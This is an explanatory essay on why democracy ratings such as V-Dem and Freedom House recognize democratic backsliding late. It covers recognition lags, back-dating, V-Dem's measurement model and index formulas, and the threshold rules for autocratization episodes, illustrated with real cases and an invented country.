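# How late experts and indices recognize democratic backsliding

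## What the democracy ratings measure and what it means for them to be late

Democratic backsliding is a gradual decline in the quality of a democracy, usually driven by an elected government. The government takes control of judicial appointments, pressures newspapers and broadcasters, and rewrites the rules for the next election. It does most of this through parliament or by referendum, so each step has a legal form and often a respectable purpose. Several organizations and many scholars rate the world's democracies, most of them once a year. In some of the best-known cases, today's data place the start of the decline years before these raters named it or moved the country into a lower category.

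In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) called slow, legal backsliding "executive aggrandizement." Elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one at a time, and each change is either put to some sort of vote or decreed by a freely elected official. Turkey is one of her main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and increased its share of the vote in 2007 and again in 2011. In 2004 his government revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists who discussed subjects the state deemed controversial. A 2010 referendum passed about two dozen constitutional amendments that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the council and the inspectors that oversee judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges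 had lost their posts. Turkish democracy did not end on any of these dates. Some of the measures also weakened military and civilian elites with poor democratic credentials, and Bermeo notes that even critics saw "a democratizing edge" in them, so observers had reasons to read the early steps as reform.

A military coup is easy to recognize. Levitsky and Ziblatt's *How Democracies Die* contrasts gradual breakdown under elected governments with Chile's 1973 coup, when air force jets bombed the presidential palace and the president was dead within hours. In a gradual breakdown, no single event is as obvious, and people who raise the alarm can seem to be exaggerating. In a 2011 survey the book cites, 51 percent of Venezuelans gave their country 8 or more out of 10 for democracy, after Hugo Chávez's government had already packed the Supreme Court and abolished presidential term limits.

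Bermeo formally defines backsliding as any weakening or removal, by the state, of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy, which includes coups. Most researchers now use the word only for piecemeal erosion, and Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, count this as one of the few points of consensus in the field. Autocratization is a broader term for any move away from democracy, sudden or slow, whether the country starts as a democracy or an autocracy.

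### Who does the rating

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks country experts detailed questions about each country and combines their answers with a statistical model. V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the number of experts at more than 4,200. Two of the resulting scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, matter most for the timing of backsliding. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) covers free elections and the freedoms they need, such as a free press and the right to form parties. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds courts, legislature and civil liberties. Researchers also use V-Dem's data to sort countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, a scheme called Regimes of the World. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of being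 free and fair.

Freedom House, an American organization, has published its survey *Freedom in the World* since 1973. According to its *FAQ*, analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100, and the totals determine whether the country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The 2026 edition drew on 134 analysts and 28 outside advisers. The early ratings, by contrast, were produced by one political scientist, Raymond Gastil, from "his own hunches and impressions", as Zerndt (2021) concludes from archival records in *Historicizing the comparative survey of freedom*. Gastil continued until 1989. Freedom House says it added outside analysts in the mid-1990s, so its ratings of Chávez's Venezuela and of Hungary after 2010 drew on their work.

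The Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of the company that publishes *The Economist*, has scored countries from 0 to 10 since 2006 and sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. Polity is an older academic dataset with a scale from −10 to +10. It mostly measures how a country chooses its executive, what constrains that executive and how open political competition is, and it barely covers the press or civil liberties. Comparative researchers relied on it heavily before V-Dem existed, and Bermeo used its regime data to count coups in democracies.

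Scholars who specialize in one country don't use a scale or a cut-off. They can publish a judgment in an essay the month they reach it, and they don't have to apply the same standard to 180 other places. Among international bodies, the European Parliament passes resolutions on the state of democracy in member countries, and it can ask the EU's governments to find a clear risk of a serious breach of the Union's founding values. A resolution has an exact date, which helps in reconstructing a timeline, but it needs a majority of politicians, some of whom may belong to the same party family as the government in question.

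### Four dates and one lag

To judge whether any of these observers was late, one has to separate four dates that discussions of backsliding often confuse. In Arden, an invented country, a party wins a large majority in 2010. In 2011 it lowers the retirement age for judges and fills the vacancies with its own people. A law professor publishes an article in 2013 arguing that Arden's democracy is in decline. A rating organization first reports a decline in March 2019, when it reclassifies Arden from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy in its yearly report. In 2021 the organization publishes a new edition of its data, using new answers from its experts, in which Arden becomes an electoral autocracy in 2016.

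| Date | Arden | Where one finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year of decline, as dated today | 2011 | the current edition of the data |
| First published warning | 2013 | the article itself |
| First published change of category | 2019 | the yearly report of that year |
| Year to which that change is now dated | 2016 | the current edition of the data |

The recognition lag is the time between the start of a decline, as dated today, and the first publication that named it. For Arden it is two years, because the law professor named the decline that early. The lag can also be calculated for each observer, and the rating organization's is eight years. Today's data file shows neither lag because of back-dating, which means assigning a change to an earlier year once someone has recognized it. The file dates Arden's change to an electoral autocracy to 2016, so a student who downloads it could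 easily assume that the organization announced the change in 2016 or 2017.

The lag depends on the year a decline is said to have started, and that year can be revised. If the 2024 edition moves the start of Arden's decline back two years to 2009, everybody's lag grows by two years, although nobody acted differently. In Venezuela's case, Levitsky and Ziblatt date Chávez's first clear steps toward authoritarianism to 2003 and wide recognition of the country as an autocracy to 2017, a gap of fourteen years. Counting from 1999, his first year in office, makes the gap eighteen years. Strictly, neither figure is a recognition lag, because 2017 is when agreement became general, and critics had called Venezuela an autocracy well before then.

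The lags also come from a selected sample, because a lag exists only where the data eventually showed a decline. Suppose a second law professor gave the same warning about a neighbouring country in 2013, and democracy there did not decline. That case has no first year of decline, so it never enters the list. Even long lags therefore cannot show how many false alarms a quicker observer would have raised.

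### Why today's data cannot show what people knew

V-Dem, now the usual source for dating a decline, released its first full dataset on 4 January 2016. Until then, the public had seen only some of the data, and only as interactive graphs, according to the Kellogg Institute's announcement. The institute's *V-Dem Data Workshop* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the University of Notre Dame, dates the first planning to 2007, a pilot study to 2011 and partial releases to 2014 and 2015.

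V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, told Tucker (2016), in *Open data and 15 million new measures of democracy*, that even that release covered its 173 countries from 1900 only up to 2012. He planned an update for the end of March 2016 that would add 2013 and 2014 for 115 countries, and 2015 as well for 60 of them.

In the first rounds of data collection, the experts answered each question for every year from 1900 to 2012, on a grid that let them fill in several years at once. They therefore rated Venezuela's 1999 more than a decade later, knowing what Chávez had gone on to do. The first ratings of Hungary after Viktor Orbán's return to office in 2010 came sooner after the events, but no one outside the project could download any ratings until 2016. The drop in Venezuela's score at the turn of the century reflects what experts later thought of those years, and the score was not available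 to anyone at the time.

Ratings of past years also change after their first release. V-Dem lets its experts revise their ratings of earlier years when they find better information. Some experts leave and others join, each new edition adds countries and years, and the model then recalculates the scores from all the answers. V-Dem warns users against comparing a score in one edition with the score for the same year in another. A researcher who wants to know how V-Dem rated Hungary's 2012 in 2017 has to use the 2017 edition, which is still available because Notre Dame's libraries keep the old versions.

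V-Dem expects such revisions to make the data more accurate, and for many questions they must, since documents surface and people talk. But an expert who knows that a country ended badly may also remember its early years as worse than they seemed at the time, which would date the start of the decline earlier and lengthen every lag. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. For 2016 onward, the archived editions at least show when a score changed, but there is no earlier edition to compare for Venezuela in 1999.

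The global decline of democracy was also dated in retrospect. Democracy Digest's *Third wave of global ‘autocratization’ may still be picking up* reports that Lindberg and the political scientist Anna Lührmann used V-Dem data to put its beginning in 1994, which nobody could have calculated at the time or in 2008. Conventional wisdom had dated the decline roughly to the 2008 financial crisis.

Freedom House publishes each edition soon after the year it covers, and its status labels are public back to the 1973 edition. Its judgement on a given year therefore comes from people who did not yet know what would happen next. This makes Freedom House's record better evidence than V-Dem's for questions about timing, even for readers who prefer V-Dem's method.

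### Slow, cautious or of another opinion

If an organization changes its assessment of a country eight years after democratic decline began, the delay may have come from slow procedures, deliberate caution, or a disagreement about what democracy is. Each cause has a different remedy.

The delay caused by procedure is the easiest to measure. V-Dem now collects all its expert ratings in January and publishes in March or April. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) appeared in March 2026 and covers January to December 2025. A law passed in December could therefore show up in a rating within about three months, but one passed in January would take about fourteen or fifteen. If an organization is already rating countries when the decline starts, the yearly cycle explains a lag of only about a year. Procedure explains a much longer lag if the index did not yet exist, as was the case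 for V-Dem and Venezuela in 1999.

Freedom House's rules make it cautious about changing scores. Freedom House (2026) starts from the previous year's scores and normally changes one only after a real-world development during the year, such as a crackdown on the media. *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016) adds that gradual change without a "signal event" enters the scores only "occasionally". Analysts must also defend their proposed scores at review meetings. These rules protect countries against an analyst's mood or politics. They work very well for coups and stolen elections, but rather badly for lawful steps that accumulate slowly. Turkey's 2010 referendum was clearly an event, so the rules did not prevent an analyst from marking it down. But they discourage lowering a score for a year in which conditions worsened without any particular event.

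An observer who disagrees that democracy is declining may have a different idea of democracy rather than be late. V-Dem says there is no consensus on what democracy means beyond "a vague notion of rule by the people", so it publishes several indices. If a government packs the courts but counts the votes honestly, someone who cares mainly about elections can report no decline and be right by that standard. Baron and colleagues also describe disputes over whether a change in norms or rhetoric counts when institutions stay intact, and whether a failed attack on democracy counts. Tomini, in a research note on autocratization, adds thresholds and false positives to the unsettled issues.

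These choices can determine whether an index shows a decline at all. Baron and colleagues compared V-Dem's index for Turkey with one that the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng built from observable facts, such as election results, limits on the executive and the number of journalists in jail. V-Dem's score falls steeply after about 2012. The other index stood at about the same level in 2020 as in 2000, so it gives no starting year from which to measure a delay. Baron and colleagues think the observable facts miss something in this case, notably the repression of protest. Freedom House makes a similar defense of its own findings against Little and Meng in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, which attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators each side uses.

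Comparing ratings over time helps to distinguish caution from disagreement. Cautious observers usually show concern before they change their verdict, either by lowering a country's scores while keeping its label or by describing serious problems in a report whose score is still mild, and they eventually come to agree with the others. Observers with different concepts of democracy can look at the same facts for twenty years and still disagree.

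We cannot yet tell whether Freedom House is late in recognizing backsliding in the United States. It gave the country 81 points for 2025, twelve fewer than for 2005, and kept it in the Free group, most of whose members it would regard as liberal democracies. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt wrote that in 2025 the country had crossed into competitive authoritarianism, a regime where parties still contest elections but incumbents routinely abuse their power to punish critics and tilt the field. Both judgments cover the same year, so slow procedure cannot explain the difference. If Freedom House is being cautious and the three scholars are right, it should move the country out of the Free group within a few editions.

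## How expert answers become a country's score

V-Dem's experts never give a country its EDI or LDI score. They answer narrow questions about one part of political life, such as the courts or the press, and V-Dem turns the answers into scores with a statistical model and a few fixed formulas. One of the questions asks about freedom from political killings, which V-Dem defines as killings by the state or its agents, without due process, to eliminate political opponents. The expert chooses one of five answers:

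- 4: There are no political killings.
- 3: There are a few isolated cases, which top leaders do not incite or approve.
- 2: Killings happen occasionally, typically without the approval of top leaders.
- 1: Killings are frequent, and top leaders do not actively work to prevent them.
- 0: Killings are systematic, and top leaders typically incite and approve them.

Suppose Arden, the invented country from the previous section, has had a few isolated cases. In June, its police shoot and kill two opposition organizers and claim that both resisted arrest.

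### The January round

Arden's experts answer the question in January, about seven months after the shooting. V-Dem groups its questions into thematic questionnaires and tries to find at least five experts per country for each, according to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). The average in the 2026 edition was 5.1. About 85 percent of the experts are academics, and at least three of every five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country they rate. V-Dem excludes people with close ties to a political party or senior officials. The experts work alone, and V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly because taking part could be dangerous in a repressive country.

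The same shooting can lead to different answers. One expert thinks two deaths are still isolated cases and stays at 3. Another has counted similar deaths in each of the last three years, calls them occasional, and moves to 2. Neither has made an obvious mistake. Experts also rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100.

Experts can date a change to the exact day, but many give one answer for the whole year. In *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2025) consider it self-evident that experts judge stretches of time as a whole rather than year by year. The online form lets them drag one answer across many years. An expert who works this way will probably keep last year's answer until something makes her reconsider. Unlike Freedom House, V-Dem has no rule that ties a change to a specific event, but this habit could delay the recognition of a slow decline in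 much the same way as such a rule.

### The measurement model

V-Dem could simply average the five answers. The average could mislead, though, because experts apply the wording more or less strictly, and some are better informed than others. V-Dem's model estimates both differences along with the country's actual level. It assumes that each expert, or rater, perceives the true level with some error and then picks the answer whose range contains what she perceived. The probability that rater r gives answer k is

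P(rater r answers k) = Φ(γ_r,k − β_r·z) − Φ(γ_r,k−1 − β_r·z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is the country's true level in that year, here its freedom from political killings. It lies on a continuous scale on which 0 is roughly the average of all countries and years, and higher is better.
- β_r is the rater's reliability. It equals 1/σ_r, where σ_r is the typical size of her errors. If β_r is close to zero, her answers are almost pure noise.
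- γ_r,k is the rater's cut-point between answer k and the next higher answer, and γ_r,k−1 is the cut-point just below answer k. Each γ equals τ/σ_r, where τ is the same cut-point measured on the scale of z. The lowest answer has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit.
- Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

V-Dem can't observe z, β or γ directly, so it estimates them together from all the answers experts worldwide have given to the question. Comparing countries is difficult because most experts rate only one. V-Dem has therefore persuaded about 600 of them to rate additional countries, and it also asks experts to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases. If one expert rates a vignette 2 and another rates the same vignette 3, the difference is evidence about their cut-points.

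The model also needs a starting estimate for each country and year. V-Dem uses the average of the raw answers, weighted by the experts' stated confidence and rescaled to match the scale of z. The model adjusts this estimate where the answers justify it, then produces 1,800 plausible values of z for each country and year. V-Dem publishes the median as the score, along with the narrowest range that contains 68 percent of the values.

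### Three raters and one changed answer

Suppose only three experts rate Arden. All have a reliability of 1, which makes γ and τ equal, and each middle answer covers one unit of the scale. Arden's true level falls from 1.0 one year to 0.3 the next, and all three experts happen to perceive it correctly in both years.

| Rater | Cut-point between 2 and 3 | Answer at level 1.0 | Answer at level 0.3 |
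| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mira | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Jonas | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Petra | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |

Only Mira gives a different answer, which is weak evidence that the country's level has changed. Her cut-point between 1 and 2 is −0.4, so the formula gives a probability of Φ(0.6 − 0.3) − Φ(−0.4 − 0.3), or 0.38, that she answers 2 at the new level. At the old level, the probability is 0.26. These raters are imprecise enough that a 2 from Mira would not have been surprising even if nothing had changed.

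Suppose that the starting estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 because the average answer has dropped, and that the cut-points and reliabilities are known. Arden's estimated level then falls from 0.77 to 0.45, less than half the true drop of 0.7. The 68 percent interval runs from 0.26 to 1.29 in the first year and from −0.07 to 0.96 in the second. Pemstein and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that users can be reasonably confident of a change if the two intervals do not overlap. These overlap over most of their length, so a careful reader would not conclude that Arden had declined. In practice, V-Dem also has to estimate the cut-points and reliabilities, which adds uncertainty. If Mira's typical error were twice as large, the estimated fall would shrink to about 0.18.

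The estimate can also exaggerate a decline. If all three cut-points had been between 0.3 and 1.0, all three raters would have moved from 3 to 2, and the estimated level would have dropped by almost a full unit. A steady decline can therefore appear as a few flat years followed by a sudden drop, and the timing of the drop depends partly on where the raters' cut-points are.

If no expert changes an answer for several years, the model treats the period as one observation. V-Dem does this to avoid overstating its confidence, since five experts who repeat the same answer for thirty years have not given thirty independent judgments. But if Arden's level slips from 1.0 to 0.65 over three years, it doesn't reach any of the three raters' cut-points, so their answers stay the same and all three years get the same score.

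The model does not assume that countries change slowly, which would add delay. V-Dem tested versions in which each year's level depended on the year before, but dropped them because they blurred sudden changes. All the raters had given Germany the lowest answer on political killings for the Holocaust years, but in these versions the country's high postwar scores pulled the estimates for those years upward.

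The model estimates reliability from patterns of agreement, so an expert who notices a decline and lowers her answers before her colleagues do may get a lower reliability and less weight. If the others later lower their own answers for those years, her estimated reliability should go up again. The effect is probably largest for questions with few raters.

### From one question to the EDI and LDI

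V-Dem weights the scores within a year by the number of days they apply. If Mira dates her change to 1 October, the new score counts for about a quarter of that year's score, and the full effect appears in the following year's score.

V-Dem then combines related questions with factor analysis, a method that extracts what several measures have in common, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the EDI's five components come from this procedure: clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (X). The other two rest on formal rules. Suffrage (S) is the share of adults with the legal right to vote, and elected officials (E) depends on whether the chief executive and the legislature owe their posts to elections. The formula is

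EDI = ½·(E × C × A × S × X) + ½·(E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The product gives a country a low score if any component is weak, because honest vote counting matters little if the opposition cannot run. The sum lets strengths in one area make up for weaknesses in another. Coppedge and colleagues found good arguments for both approaches and gave them equal weight. They report that the choice of weights has little effect on how countries compare, since versions of the index with other weights correlate with the official one at 0.94 to 0.99.

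The LDI combines the EDI with a liberal component, L. This is the average of three indices, which cover judicial constraints on the executive, legislative constraints on the executive, and equality before the law and individual liberty. The formula is

LDI = ¼·EDI^1.585 + ¼·L + ½·EDI^1.585·L

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component gets an LDI of exactly 0.5. It also carries the uncertainty in the individual questions through to the indices, so both have uncertainty intervals.

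These formulas determine how much a particular attack on democracy lowers each index. Suppose Arden scores 1 on elected officials and suffrage and 0.9 on everything else, which gives it an EDI of 0.83 and an LDI of 0.74. If the government packs the courts and judicial constraints fall from 0.9 to 0.6, the LDI drops to 0.68, but the EDI does not change because it includes no measure of the courts. If freedom of expression fell by the same amount instead, the EDI would drop to 0.67 and the LDI to 0.59.

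The police shooting would have far less effect than either. Political killings are one of 23 indicators behind the liberal component and are not part of the EDI. Court-packing often comes early in backsliding, but V-Dem uses the EDI to decide whether an episode of autocratization has begun, so the choice of index can itself delay recognition.

### Serbia and the yearly recalculation

V-Dem's published scores are not final, because it recalculates all past years for each new edition. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "correction of scores reported in previous years' reports."

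Arden's score for a past year can change even if its long-serving experts don't revise their old answers. A new expert rates the current year and at least the four years before she was recruited, so she judges those earlier years knowing what followed. New experts may also use the answer categories differently because they have a shorter period in mind, and V-Dem adjusts the starting estimates for the average difference between them and the long-serving experts. Arden's past scores can change even without new or revised answers about Arden, because new ratings and vignettes elsewhere alter the estimated cut-points.

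V-Dem's staff check for suspicious revisions by looking for experts who change many past answers in the same direction when their colleagues do not, and for experts whose latest answers all jump at once. In principle, this could exclude the ratings of an expert who noticed a real decline early. That is very unlikely, because V-Dem presumes that its experts are right and has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen people in ten years.

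In the current data, Serbia's decline began before the government that Nord and colleagues hold responsible for it took office. They use 2009 as the last year before the decline, and Serbia's LDI has since fallen by 0.313, more than that of any other country in the same group except Hungary. They date its change to an electoral autocracy to 2014 and blame President Aleksandar Vučić and his Serbian Progressive Party for undermining elections, but that party entered government only in 2012.

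V-Dem could not have used its Regimes of the World classification to report Serbia's 2014 change until about three years later, however alert its experts were. The paper that introduced the classification dates from 2017. The first *Democracy Report* also came out that year, since the 2026 report is the tenth in a yearly series. V-Dem's updates of March 2015 and March 2016 covered only 54 and 76 countries, and the first update for all countries followed in April 2017. The archived reports from 2017 onward should show when V-Dem first put Serbia below the line. Freedom House kept Serbia in the Free group until its 2019 edition, which moved the country to Partly Free.

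Back-dating continues in the newest data. The 2026 report adds ten to the list of countries in an episode of autocratization. It sets the last year before the decline at 2012 for Croatia and 2015 for Cambodia, where small yearly losses added up over a decade until they were large enough to count as an episode.

### How Freedom House does it

Freedom House's analysts, outside advisers and staff settle each country's points by discussion at a review meeting, rather than with a model as V-Dem does. Ten of the 25 questions cover political rights, for up to 40 points, and fifteen cover civil liberties, for up to 60. Freedom House weights the two totals equally when it combines them to classify a country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free, so a point for political rights counts one and a half times as much as a point for civil liberties.

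The meeting serves the same purpose as V-Dem's cut-points and vignettes, since people who have read about many countries can object if one analyst is too strict. But the published score doesn't show how much they disagreed. If three people wanted to take a point from Arden and five did not, the score is the same as if all eight had wanted to leave it unchanged. V-Dem would at least report a wider interval for a split like this than for full agreement.

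The two procedures are also slow in different situations. After a definite event like the shooting in Arden, Freedom House's analyst can take off a point in the next edition, and the score stays lower unless conditions improve. At V-Dem, the same event may change one answer out of five and barely change the index. If judges in Arden instead become gradually more timid over six years, without a new law or a scandal, Freedom House's rules give its analysts little reason to lower the score in any one of those years. V-Dem's experts can lower their ratings whenever they are convinced of the change, including their ratings for earlier years.

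### Where the delay enters

- The yearly cycle of both organizations accounts for about fifteen months at most.
- V-Dem's weighting by days can postpone most of the effect of a late change by another year.
- A decline that stays within one answer category has no effect on V-Dem's scores, however many years it lasts. For Arden's three raters, the level could drift from 1.0 to just above 0.6 without changing an answer.
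- If one expert notices a decline before the others, the interval can stay wide until they agree with her. There is no upper limit on this delay either.
- An index that leaves out the affected institution never registers the damage directly. The EDI will not respond to court-packing until elections, parties or the press suffer as well.
- Gaps in V-Dem's early coverage delayed some ratings by up to about three years. The complete updates since 2017 have removed this cause.
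- Freedom House may wait for an event before it lowers a score, which can take years if the government avoids open confrontations.
- A Freedom House status can stay the same for decades while the points fall, as it has in the United States.

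## The cut-off rules that turn a falling score into a verdict

V-Dem scores every country every year, but a drop from 0.81 to 0.79 doesn't settle whether a democracy is in decline. The drop could be noise, a single bad year or the start of a longer fall. V-Dem's yearly reports apply two sets of cut-offs to the scores. Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) determines whether a country is listed as in decline, and Regimes of the World determines which of four regime categories it belongs to. Both are applied mechanically, so one can calculate how much delay they add.

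### When a decline counts as an episode

A possible episode of autocratization opens when a country's EDI falls by more than 0.01 within a year. V-Dem confirms the episode and lists the country only when the losses add up to more than 0.1. It then back-dates the episode's start to the first of those yearly falls. Nord and colleagues treat smaller losses as fluctuations that could come from uncertainty in the data.

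Suppose a country's EDI falls by 0.03 a year, beginning in 2021. By the end of 2023 it has lost 0.09, and the edition published in spring 2024 shows no episode. The 2024 score brings the loss to 0.12, and the spring 2025 edition shows an episode that began in 2021.

Real declines pause, and sometimes a country partly recovers, so the method also needs rules for when an episode is over. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, give these default values:

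| Rule | Change in the EDI |
| --- | --- |
| A possible episode opens | a fall of at least 0.01 in one year |
| V-Dem confirms the episode | a total fall of at least 0.10 |
| A pause ends the episode | five years without another yearly fall of at least 0.01 |
| A sudden recovery ends it | a rise of at least 0.03 in one year |
| A gradual recovery ends it | a rise of at least 0.10 within five years |

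They chose five years because that is the typical length of an electoral cycle. An episode officially ends in the last year with a fall of at least 0.01, so flat years at the end do not count. The rule on gradual recovery had no effect in the 2020 data, because a jump of 0.03 in a single year always came first. Nord and colleagues mention some smaller adjustments for the 2026 edition, but the thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1 are unchanged.

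Once an episode has begun, even yearly losses below 0.01 count toward the total. For a rise in democracy, the code in the V-Dem Institute's *Get episodes of regime transformation (ERT)* subtracts the lowest EDI in the possible episode from the highest and checks whether the difference is at least 0.1.

The rule on sudden recovery can hide a decline. Suppose the EDI of Arden, the invented country from the earlier sections, falls from 0.83 to 0.75 over a few years, rises to 0.78 after a well-run election, and then falls to 0.70. Arden has lost 0.13 altogether. But the rise of 0.03 ended the first possible episode at a loss of 0.08, and the second has also reached only 0.08. Neither loss is large enough to count, so Arden stays off the list.

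Nord and colleagues point out that V-Dem reassesses its election-specific questions only in election years. If a government starts to interfere with the electoral process just after a vote, the answers to those questions may not change until the next election, four or five years later. The press and civil society scores can fall in the meantime, but the EDI will understate the damage.

The thresholds are the same for all countries, however uncertain their scores. Nord and colleagues say the method takes measurement uncertainty into account, but it seems to do so only through the size of the thresholds. Edgell and colleagues list the EDI's central estimate, without its uncertainty interval, as the only variable needed to identify an autocratization episode. A loss of 0.08 therefore doesn't count even if every expert on the country agrees it happened. The opposite error, a confirmed episode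 that rests on very uncertain scores, is less of a worry at present, because Nord and colleagues report that for the 44 countries now on the list, the EDI intervals at the start of the episode and in 2025 do not overlap.

### Why V-Dem calls the method conservative

Nord and colleagues call ERT "very 'conservative'" about asserting that a country has entered an episode. They want to avoid false positives caused by measurement error and noise. V-Dem's reports have used the method only since 2024. Earlier reports compared each country's latest score with its score ten years before, and so could not distinguish an ongoing decline from one that had recently stopped.

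This caution makes the most recent years in any edition look better than they will in later editions. A slow decline that began in 2024 is missing from the 2025 count, but if it continues, a later edition will add it to the counts for both years. Four of the ten countries that V-Dem first listed in 2026 (Croatia, Cambodia, Togo and the United Kingdom) were already declining in 2021 by the new dating, which has raised the count for that year.

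In the 2026 edition, the number of countries in decline peaks at 50 in 2021 and drops to 44 in 2025. Nord and colleagues warn against concluding that the global wave of autocratization has crested, partly because the latest count may still rise. Even if the true number had stayed at 50, the data would probably show a dip at the end, since some of the slower recent declines would not yet have reached the 0.1 cut-off. Anyone looking for a trend in the yearly totals should therefore discount the last few years.

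V-Dem is also late to recognize that a decline has ended. The episode in the Comoros is now dated as ending in 2020, but V-Dem's 2025 report still listed it as ongoing. It dropped off the list in 2026, after five years of stability at a low level.

If a country falls from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy, Edgell and colleagues continue to treat it as a democracy until it either holds a national election as an autocracy or stays in the lower category for five years. They assume that the old regime persists until they have information to the contrary. Once they are certain that democracy has broken down, they date the breakdown to the year of the original fall. A country that falls to electoral autocracy shortly after an election could therefore remain a democracy in the ERT data for another four or five years, and later editions would not show the delay. A fall to closed autocracy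 counts immediately.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators also object to these rules. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, they call the start and end points of episodes "in many respects arbitrary" and say they would rather compare all countries over the same fixed period. It would be hard to argue that 0.1 is a better threshold than 0.08 or 0.12, and either alternative would change the list. The V-Dem Institute's free software package, *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*, comes with an app in which readers can change the thresholds and see which episodes appear or disappear.

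### The line between democracy and autocracy

Regimes of the World classifies a country by where it stands in a given year, regardless of the direction of change. Its numerical rules come from Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, and combine V-Dem's indices with some of its individual questions, which are scored from 0 to 4.

| Category | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
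| Liberal democracy | All conditions for an electoral democracy, plus access to justice above 3 for both men and women, transparent law enforcement above 3, and a liberal component above 0.8 |
| Electoral democracy | Multiparty elections above 2, free and fair elections above 2, and an EDI above 0.5 |
| Electoral autocracy | Fails at least one condition for an electoral democracy, but scores above 1 on multiparty elections for both the executive and the legislature |
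| Closed autocracy | Fails at least one of the conditions for an electoral autocracy |

Without the separate conditions on elections, a country with a lively press and active parties might stay above 0.5 even if its elections were not free and fair. The 0.5 cut-off is based on the idea that a country above the midpoint is more democratic than not.

Lührmann and colleagues concede that where to draw such a line is "inevitably, an arbitrary decision." They cite the political scientist Matthijs Bogaards, who found that researchers had separated democracies from other regimes in at least 14 ways using Freedom House's ratings and at least 18 ways using Polity's scores. V-Dem places countries in a grey zone when they are too close to a line to classify confidently.

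Lührmann and colleagues also describe their classification, Regimes of the World, as conservative, but their caution applies to calling a country a democracy, whereas ERT's applies to saying that a country is in decline. They compared their classification with several other datasets and found disagreements in 7 to 12 percent of all country-years. In these cases, Regimes of the World more often classified countries with manipulated elections and restricted freedoms as electoral autocracies. When a country is getting worse, this caution leads to an earlier verdict, while ERT's delays it.

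The two sets of rules can classify the same event differently. When Arden's government packs the courts, as in the previous section, the EDI stays at 0.83 and no episode opens. But the liberal component drops from 0.9 to exactly 0.8. A country must score above 0.8 to count as a liberal democracy, so Arden becomes an electoral democracy in that year's data. Someone who follows only the list of declining countries would miss this change.

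*A Framework for Understanding Regime Transformation*, the paper that introduced the ERT data, covers 680 episodes of improvement or decline from 1900 to 2019. Only about 32 percent of them led to a change from democracy to autocracy or back. Some of the others could not have done so, because a country that is already an autocracy cannot fall out of democracy. Still, an observer who waited for a country to cross the line would have missed most of these episodes.

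### How long a steady decline goes unrecognized

If a country's score falls at a constant pace, the delay follows from simple arithmetic. The calculation needs three quantities:

- θ is the total loss at which the rule declares a decline, 0.1 for ERT.
- v is the loss per year.
- d is the time in years between the moment when the loss reaches θ and the publication of the verdict.

The loss after t years is v·t, so it reaches θ after θ/v years. Publication takes another d years, during which the country loses a further v·d. This gives

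time to recognition ≈ θ/v + d

loss at recognition ≈ θ + v·d

Under V-Dem's yearly cycle, the delay d can range from about three to fifteen months. This example uses one year for simplicity. If a country's score falls by 0.02 a year, it takes five years to reach the 0.1 cut-off and one more to be recognized, by which time the score has fallen by 0.12. If it falls by 0.2 a year, it reaches the cut-off in half a year and is recognized after 1.5 years, but by then the score has fallen by 0.30.

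Both speeds occur, at least on the LDI, for which Nord and colleagues publish the totals. Serbia has lost just under 0.02 a year since 2009. India has lost 0.309 since 2008, which is also just under 0.02 a year. A loss of 0.2 in one year is about as fast as the decline during a coup. The United States lost 0.18 in 2025, and since 2000 only six countries have had a larger one-year drop, five of them in military coups and one, Tunisia, when its own president seized power.

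Recognizing slow declines sooner requires a different improvement than recognizing fast ones sooner. The table shows what would happen if V-Dem halved either the threshold or the time to publication.

| Rule | Decline of 0.02 a year | Decline of 0.2 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold 0.1, publication after 1 year | 6 years, loss 0.12 | 1.5 years, loss 0.30 |
| Threshold 0.05, publication after 1 year | 3.5 years, loss 0.07 | 1.25 years, loss 0.25 |
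| Threshold 0.1, publication after 6 months | 5.5 years, loss 0.11 | 1 year, loss 0.20 |

The threshold causes most of the delay in the slow decline, so faster publication would hardly help. In the fast decline, most of the delay is the wait for publication, which is also when most of the damage happens. The two parts of the delay are equal when the score falls at a rate of θ/d, or 0.1 a year with these values. Most backsliding is slower than that, so the threshold usually matters more.

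The same formulas work for Regimes of the World if θ is the distance to the cut-off. Arden's EDI of 0.83 is 0.33 above the line between democracy and autocracy. If it fell by 0.02 a year, it would reach the line after 16.5 years, and the change would be published a year later, unless Arden's elections failed one of the separate conditions first. A weaker democracy that starts at 0.55 would cross after 2.5 years, well before ERT confirmed an episode. A change of category is therefore a very late warning for a strong democracy, but it can be an early one for a country that starts close to the line.

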